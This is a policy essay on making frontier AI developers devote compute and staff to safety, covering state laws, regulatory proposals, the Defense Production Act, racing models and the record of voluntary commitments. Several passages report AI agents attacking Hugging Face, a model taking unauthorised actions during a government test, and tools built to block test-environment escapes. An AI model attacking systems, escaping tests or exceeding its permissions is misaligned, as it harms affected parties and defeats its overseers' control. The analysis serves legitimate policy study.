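California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on frameworks and incident reports. Neither law sets a minimum for safety spending, staff or compute, although SB 53 does begin planning for a public computing cluster. Lehane (2026) notes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI has supported both laws and Illinois's SB 315. Listing the three laws together doesn't show whether the Illinois law directly affects developers' resources.

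Publishing and following a framework takes some staff time, and a company that promises particular tests has to run them. But ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) argues that the state laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company the size of Anthropic, which spent about that much on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026.

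In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### The proposals of 2026

Some AI developers have themselves asked for binding rules. In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay the release of models that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz reported. Under its proposal, penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

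In September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wants governments to agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop. He writes that if OpenAI can't meet such a standard without slowing capability growth, the standard should come first. But he doesn't explicitly ask for governments to have the power to block a release.

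ARI, which had proposed the tax credit in 2025, published the most detailed plan. Haykel co-wrote the plan. Under it, the government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and could raise them later, but could never accept a lower margin of safety. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
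|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The few well-funded companies with the most capable systems | Those with a model that takes at least 10²⁶ operations to train and at least $100 million a year in training costs |
| Who checks | At least one independent evaluator reviews the developer's tests | Independent assessors under common national requirements | Government examiners, with accredited private verifiers later if enough exist |
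| Power to stop a model | Government can block or delay release | Shared standards for slowing or stopping | Government can halt development, internal use or release, subject to a court |

As Quartz, Lehane and ARI describe them, none of these proposals would require developers to devote a minimum share of their budget, staff or compute to safety. Their effect on how developers allocate resources would depend on how hard the tests were and what happened to a developer that failed.

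ARI's emergency power shows how strong that effect could be. A senior official could stop a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In less urgent cases, a developer's own framework would have to state when the developer will stop, and ARI suggests halting work during disputes over whether a precaution is adequate. A developer with billions of dollars of chips idle during such a dispute would have a strong reason to put its best engineers on the problem.

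ARI would also apply the rules to models that a developer uses only internally. A test that applied only before sale would not have stopped the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face, or given their developer a reason to move staff to containment sooner.

American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so critics can object that the rules would let them take the lead. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead. It thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could delay its developers by a few months and keep its lead, but a delay of several years would require China to accept similar limits.

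## The case for government mobilisation

Subsidies, liability and rules all leave developers to move their own compute and staff to safety work, and they do so only once a price, a lawsuit or a failed test gives them a reason. Supporters of mobilisation fear that the danger will arrive before that happens. They want government to decide directly what scarce compute and researchers work on, as American agencies did with metals and factories between 1940 and 1945.

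Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. If that brings serious danger, lawsuits and research credits may be too slow to matter. Binding rules are slow too. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission was not due to gain power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models until two years later. With the same delay, a country that passed a similar law 18 months before the danger arrived would get its enforcement powers six months too late.

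Developers also can't rely on each other to divert resources at the same time. Suppose two of them privately agree that a fifth of their research compute should go to alignment. Neither can see what the other's chips are running, so both have reason to wait. If an order reached every developer on the same day, none would lose sales to faster rivals by complying. A binding rule could have the same effect, but each company would then do the work and report on itself. Officials would rely less on such reports if they assigned the chips themselves.

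Government could also lend one company's chips to another company's researchers. Suppose safety output rises with the square root of the number of researchers times the number of chips. One developer has 100 alignment researchers, another has 10, and a rule requires each to reserve 10,000 chips for safety work. Their outputs are √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 and √(10 × 10,000) = 316, or 1,316 together. If all 110 researchers share all 20,000 chips, the output is √(110 × 20,000) = 1,483, about 13 percent more. The first year's gain would disappear if everyone lost six weeks of work to the reorganisation, so the case for mobilisation depends mainly on speed and trust.

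The case for mobilisation also depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If they are ten years away, a legislature has time to pass a rule, see how it works and amend it, so there is little reason to accept the mistakes of officials who choose experiments in a hurry. An American mobilisation order would also not bind Chinese developers, and neither would an American rule.

### Who has proposed what

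Samuel Hammond made an early proposal for government mobilisation in Politico and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted government to make the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence, to compel their companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to build its own data centres, some cut off from outside networks.

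Under Hammond's plan, low-risk work with existing models would continue as before. Anyone developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have to disclose plans, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres. Outside researchers would get compute there for interpretability, which Hammond thought the market neglected.

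Hammond wanted government to train models more powerful than companies found economical, including some it had reason to think dangerous, so that researchers could learn how they fail before companies built them. He did not want to slow AI down, and much of the work he proposed would advance AI capabilities for the sake of safety. He accepted that it might produce the system he feared, but preferred to discover the danger under controlled conditions.

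In 2023, a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's looked ample for a government AI project. Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in current dollars and the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so the same budget would have paid for at least 120 such runs. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, $24 billion would last it about seven months. To work at the scale of AI developers in 2026, a government project would need far more than $24 billion or a good deal of the developers' compute.

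*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more drastic design, in which the US government brings development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work) into a single project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but proposes ways to make such a project safer. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage would need a safety case. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and the board would set limits on automated AI research.

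None of the paper's seven safety features sets a minimum share of compute or staff for safety work. A national project would lose no customers to domestic rivals by pausing, so it could devote a much larger share of both to safety than a company can. But its leaders might be racing another country. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a Manhattan Project-like programme dedicated to reaching artificial general intelligence first. A project with that aim could easily do less safety work than the companies do now.

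Emergency recruitment is a much more modest idea. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI in November 2025, finds that the US government has too few AI security experts to handle a crisis such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. Even the government's faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. The report's most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. The government would vet and train them in advance, then call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

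A reserve corps would help government respond to an accident, but it would add little long-term alignment research. Many of the obvious recruits already do safety work. If a developer with 100 safety researchers lent 20 of them to the government, it would lose a fifth of its safety staff, perhaps during an accident caused by its own models.

| Design | Effect on private compute | What government adds | Effect on private staff |
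|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run safety project (Foundation for American Innovation) | The largest training runs move to government data centres; companies direct the rest | Secure data centres and research funding | Companies must collaborate on safety research |
| Single national project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Government could take over the compute needed for frontier training | Management, a board and auditors | Researchers would have to join the project to do frontier work |
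| Emergency recruitment (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | None | Temporary expert staff | Volunteers leave their jobs for short periods |

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main American law for directing industry is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Defense Production Act's three remaining parts, or titles.

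Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President give government orders priority, so companies must accept them and fill them before other work. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used this power for vaccine-related contracts during the pandemic. Title I also gives the President a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets them and for what purpose.

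According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Act's wording ties these findings to controlling a material's general distribution in the market, so a single priority order may not need them. Compute could reasonably be called scarce, given the rise in rental prices in 2026.

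Under Title III, the President can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of things that national defence needs. The government might help build a secure data centre, or promise to buy safety testing for five years so that a company could hire a team. Companies can decline these offers, so Title III on its own is a public incentive rather than mobilisation.

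Title III funding is also small compared with spending on frontier AI. The Act's fund can keep at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year, about what Anthropic spent on compute in a week in the third quarter of 2026. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. The Defense Department has requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027, but $18.8 billion of that is for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions.

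Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies and arrange agreements between them. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of certain safety tests. The Trump administration withdrew the requirement in January 2025. The government could use a new survey to ask every frontier developer how it divides its compute and staff, which outsiders can't currently find out.

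Voluntary agreements under Title VII of the Defense Production Act could make it easier for rivals to cooperate. Competitors that agree to limit capability work risk an antitrust suit, but companies that act within an agreement approved under the Act have a defence. In June 2026, President Trump invoked this power to bring munitions makers together over supply problems, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. Under such an agreement, frontier developers could each commit to moving a fifth of their research compute to safety. But joining would be voluntary, and the developers would still need a way to check on each other.

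The original Act gave the President much stronger powers. Congress let four of its seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Those titles included powers to requisition property, limit prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. The President therefore can't use the Act today to seize a data centre outright or to stop one developer from outbidding another for researchers.

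Presidents have nevertheless used what remains of the Act for a wide range of purposes, including clean energy, minerals and natural gas. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. This history would make it easier to bring AI safety under the Act. But the energy and minerals programmes mostly offered companies money under Title III, so they provide little evidence of how courts would treat a Title I order that a company opposed.

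### Whether the Act is in force

In early December 2026, the Act is fully in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress let most of it lapse in October and November 2025, then revived it with short extensions. The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House now wants another stopgap that would last until 31 March. Congress could extend the Act in the same bill.

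If the Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Contracts that already had priority would continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements and the one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order. The government could therefore still help developers cooperate, but it couldn't issue a new order to a company that refused.

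A longer extension might come with tighter limits. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to September 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A President who wanted to prevent an AI disaster would then probably have to declare a national emergency before anything had happened. In August, the bill still had no counterpart in the Senate.

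### Cloud capacity and research

Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, so a priority order for chip time, which cloud companies already sell, seems to fit the text fairly well. Developers rent much of their compute from these companies, so the government could send the order to a cloud company, which would have to serve the government before the developer.

The government would find it harder to direct the use of chips that a developer owns and keeps for itself. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can generally reject a priority order for something it doesn't sell. Officials would then need to use the broader allocation power, where their legal authority is less certain. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that government might use the Act to monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training outside a national project.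 A literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but whether it is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

It would be even harder for the government to compel research. An inspector can check whether a company delivered a million chip-hours, but no company can promise to discover a reliable way of detecting deception in a model. Work with a clear specification, such as running a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests on a particular model, falls between the two. If a company already sells such testing, a priority order could probably require it to run the government's tests first. If it doesn't, the company could object that Title I lets the government claim an existing service but not require a new one. Hammond's proposal to compel rivals to collaborate on alignment would probably need a new law.

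### Why staff are harder to command than chips

The power to impose priorities under Title I does not cover employment contracts. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the country has no civilian labour draft. Even a military draft would need new legislation. Title VII provides for a pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service, but they are volunteers.

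An order could still redirect staff through their employers, because managers can quickly move engineers from capability experiments to safety experiments. Engineers who objected could resign. If the order covered every frontier developer, resignations might be limited because there would be fewer capability jobs elsewhere, but smaller companies and foreign developers would still be hiring. Those who stayed could do the minimum, which matters more in research than in routine work because a supervisor can't easily tell whether slow progress is due to a lack of effort or a hard problem.

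Moving the same people into government would create further obstacles. The Institute for Law & AI notes that many hold shares or share options in their employers, which federal conflict-of-interest rules might require them to sell. Many also aren't US citizens and can't get the clearances that some crisis work requires. A secret national project might therefore have enough chips but lose many of the people who know how to use them.

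### An order for one data centre

Suppose the President wants to reserve 20 percent of a data centre's 100,000 chips for a year of alignment experiments. A frontier developer rents all of the chips from a cloud company.

The President, or a department acting for him, would first have to determine that the experiments were necessary or appropriate for national defence, perhaps by citing the attack on Hugging Face. The Commerce Department would probably issue the order, because a 2012 executive order makes it responsible for most industrial goods and services that no other department covers. It could place a priority order with the cloud company for time on 20,000 chips, or use the allocation power to make the company reserve that capacity for later government orders (a "set-aside" in the department's regulations).

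The Act doesn't settle who would choose the experiments. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and would be a natural choice. It could invite proposals from universities and companies, but the chips might stand idle while its staff assessed the proposals. Giving the chips to the developer's own alignment team would be quicker, but the developer could then move the team's existing chips to capability work, as it could with a grant of compute.

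A priority order is a purchase, so the government would pay. At $3 an hour each, 20,000 chips would cost about $526 million for the year. The $84 million that IFP wants Congress to give CAISI annually would cover about 58 days of that. The developer would presumably stop paying rent on the chips it lost, but it would not be compensated for the delay to its research. If it had used the whole building for capability work, then under Gan's assumption about compute, that work would slow to √0.8, or about 89 percent, of its former pace. The developer would have little chance of recovering damages from the cloud company, because the Act protects companies that obey an order.

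A set-aside could be more contentious. If Commerce reserved the chips but placed no orders, the cloud company would lose the rent and could argue that the government had taken its property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

To contest the order, the cloud company could ask Commerce for an exception on grounds of exceptional hardship, then appeal within the department. It would normally have to comply in the meantime. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for such a company, but also up to a year in prison. Either company could also sue in federal court, arguing that alignment experiments aren't national defence, that the President skipped a required finding, or that Congress never meant the Act to authorise such an order.

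In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The government would have a stronger case here, since it would be relying on a statute and buying a service rather than taking over the building. But a judge could suspend the order while the case was heard, and a six-month suspension would use up half the year for which the President wanted the chips.

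## Whether voluntary commitments survive competition

If a developer promised 20,000 chips to safety work and kept its promise, the government would not need to fight over them in court. Since 2023, frontier developers have made promises about compute, testing and the conditions under which they would stop training. The main reason to doubt these promises is that a developer that keeps them may lose to a rival that doesn't.

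### A race that rewards skimping

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

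Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they return to complete safety. A high µ also helps, because skimping gains little when skill matters much more than risk-taking.

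More information can make the race more dangerous. With the same numbers, two teams in the model that can see each other's capabilities face a 67 percent chance of disaster, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety effort to stay ahead. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing capabilities, but not about publishing safety effort. The teams can't make promises, so the model doesn't show whether they would keep them if they could check on each other.

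In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that one side's restraint can influence the other's. A laboratory game has far lower stakes than a race between companies, so the experiment suggests which way falling behind would push companies, but not how strongly.

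### Two developers and a promise

In the following game, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to give 30 percent or 5 percent of their research compute to safety. The payoffs are invented and cover everything the developers care about, including their own losses from accidents.

| | B gives 30% | B gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A gives 30% | 45 each | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A gives 5% | A gets 60, B gets 0 | 20 each |

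Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to give 30 percent or 5 percent of their resources to safety work. If B gives 30 percent, A's payoff is 45 if it also gives 30 percent and 60 if it gives 5. If B gives 5 percent, A's payoff is zero if it gives 30 percent and 20 if it gives 5. A therefore does better by giving 5 percent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 20, when they could have had 45 if both had given 30 percent. Exchanging promises to give 30 percent doesn't help, because each developer still gains by breaking its promise.

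Now suppose a developer faces a penalty if it gives only 5 percent to safety. The penalty could be a fine, or the loss of researchers and customers who dislike broken promises. Skimping gains A 15 if B is careful and 20 if B skimps. A penalty above 20 therefore makes 30 percent the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty below 15 doesn't change either developer's choice.

Between 15 and 20, each developer wants to match the other, so both may settle on 30 percent or both on 5, and trust decides which. A gives 30 percent if it thinks the probability that B will do so is greater than

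(20 − charge) / 5

That probability is 40 percent with a charge of 18 and 80 percent with a charge of 16. A believable promise from B could raise A's confidence above that level. Voluntary commitments are therefore most useful when developers already face a substantial charge for carelessness, but one slightly too small to make them careful by itself.

Real developers also compete repeatedly. Suppose each will switch to 5 percent permanently if the other ever cheats. A developer that cheats then gains 15 at once but loses 25 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above 37.5 percent, each does better by keeping the promise, even without a charge. But developers can punish only the cheating they detect, and they can't see how rivals use their chips. A developer that expects automated AI research to give it a decisive lead may also think there won't be another round.

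Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that the race would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three developers adopted the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. If only one adopted that share, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, and much of the reduction in risk would be lost.

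In Gan's model, fear of losing the race causes most of the haste. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the period, by 0.083. Without a prize for arriving first, a developer would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would put half their compute into research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, without establishing that real developers face one that strong.

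In the model, a promise about safety compute would also leave much of the danger in place. If every developer gave 25 percent of its compute to safety but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. A promise to limit speed would reduce the danger more, but a developer that kept it while others did not would also lose much more.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

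In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

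OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by that date, excluding anything it acquired later. If the company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25 percent of its total by 2027. The promise would therefore have become easier to keep as the company grew.

But the team struggled to get chips from the start, or soon after. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The company reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, told the team when leaders had refused these requests, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

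The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment, but Leike's public account supports what they said about the compute shortage. The sources disagreed about when it began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. Competition for customers probably contributed to the shortage, but the quarrel inside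 OpenAI may have too.

The budget process would have made the promise hard to keep even without that quarrel. Each quarter, managers had to choose between alignment experiments that might matter in several years and product or capability experiments that might matter in months. Because the promise covered four years, they could postpone the safety work each quarter without formally breaking it. The team would have needed either reserved chips or a leader influential enough to win these budget disputes.

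In a 2024 reply to questions from US senators, OpenAI wrote that its 20 percent compute commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it continued to uphold the commitment. In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this reading. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts product safety towards the 20 percent, it is using a broader definition than it announced.

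OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the compute it promised, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It is therefore too early to say the company has broken the literal promise, but the promise didn't protect the team OpenAI had presented as its main effort.

### Promises to the White House

OpenAI was also among the companies that made eight broader commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects including testing, sharing information, protecting model weights and research on risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole group settled any disagreements.

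The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. The leading developers appear to have met most of what they promised, at least by this measure.

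Companies did better on measures that help them sell products. All 16 described what their models could do, which customers want to know. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 may have had good security that they kept secret. Others mostly didn't develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them.

One indicator measured whether companies empowered their trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company had to identify such a team and provide evidence that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection did so. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not meet this indicator. A company can therefore score well on voluntary commitments without showing that it gives safety staff enough resources.

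Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have done something. A company with a high score might have done the same work without making the promise. They suggest that the first companies to sign scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that could have been expensive to keep. The policy listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which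 "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

The promise seems to have moved engineers to safety work while it was in force. A new model could not go on sale without the required safeguards, so teams had reason to build them quickly. In a February post, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with speeding up the development of filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated those safeguards in May 2025 and says the burden was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. These are Anthropic's own claims about the value of its policy, but a promise could plausibly spread this way while it is fairly easy to keep.

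On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive objecting to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

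Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. A single company might also be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models. For example, RAND, a research organisation, found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

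In the new policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. The company weakened its promise because it expected competition, before it had to make the full sacrifice that keeping the promise would require. Changing the policy openly was better than breaking it secretly, because rivals and governments could plan accordingly. But the change also gave them reason to doubt any promise to stop at a later stage, when stopping would mean giving up more.

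Anthropic's new policy still promises to delay development and deployment under some conditions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

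These conditions make sense in the two-developer game. A developer with a large lead can be careful without losing to its rival, and a developer that expects its rival to be careful may be willing to match it. But a single careless competitor at the frontier could release Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still lists the appendix on competitors.

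The new policy also requires risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic doesn't treat as hard commitments. Managers who must publicly grade their progress have some reason to assign staff to these goals. But the company doesn't have to stop training a model if it misses a goal, so the roadmap gives managers less reason to act quickly than the original promise did.

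### Reorganisations and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left the company. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

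The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said these staff reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

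Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change to the preparedness team, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI reduced the share of its staff working on safety. Combining safety and research could help if it gave safety researchers earlier access to new models, but it could also leave them reporting to a manager who needs the same chips to meet capability targets. The effect depends on who makes the final decision when safety work and capability targets conflict, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

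The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves also comes from the same summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't resolve an alert within that time, the tools pause the activity.

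OpenAI's pause partly fulfilled an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Altman as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outpacing safety. OpenAI had also said that it couldn't rule out a critical level of danger in its upcoming model, Astra. But it announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework that defined this level. Standards revised during an emergency may improve, but they may also become easier to meet.

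A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents it had reported in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The company also built a tool to block attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

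These pauses lasted only two weeks at OpenAI and several weeks at Anthropic, whereas Gan's common rule would add 51 months to development. Pausing a training run also doesn't automatically move its chips to safety experiments. The new monitoring tools are clearer evidence of safety work, but Nolan gives no figure for the compute or staff devoted to them.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. That is a large number compared with Olson's rough estimate of the whole safety field, although her estimate may not include security engineers. The transfer began in April, so the July attacks can't have prompted it. Nolan, writing in September, doesn't mention an end date or a reversal. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the move, because better security makes its models harder to steal as well as reducing the danger they pose to the public.

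The incidents probably made it easier for both companies to pause by making it more damaging to continue. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Employees and senior leaders at several frontier developers had also signed the July letter asking for help with pacing. In the two-developer game, this pressure raises the penalty for carelessness, and a rival's public support for restraint makes it safer to be careful.

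That pressure may fade as people forget the incidents, while customers can leave for a better model at any time. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The pauses show that developers will accept a delay of a few weeks after a serious failure, but not that they would accept a delay of months because of a test result alone, with a competitor close behind and no public scandal.

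### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Other industries have relied on voluntary safety promises for much longer. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. At the end of the decade, the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, which committed its members to better environmental and safety practices. Members largely assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

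King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. A member could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

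American nuclear operators faced a similar threat to their shared reputation after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced inspectors to every plant and grades its performance. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute let chief executives compare their plants with others, so a poor grade embarrassed them in front of their peers. A poor grade could also raise a plant's premiums at the industry's mutual insurer.

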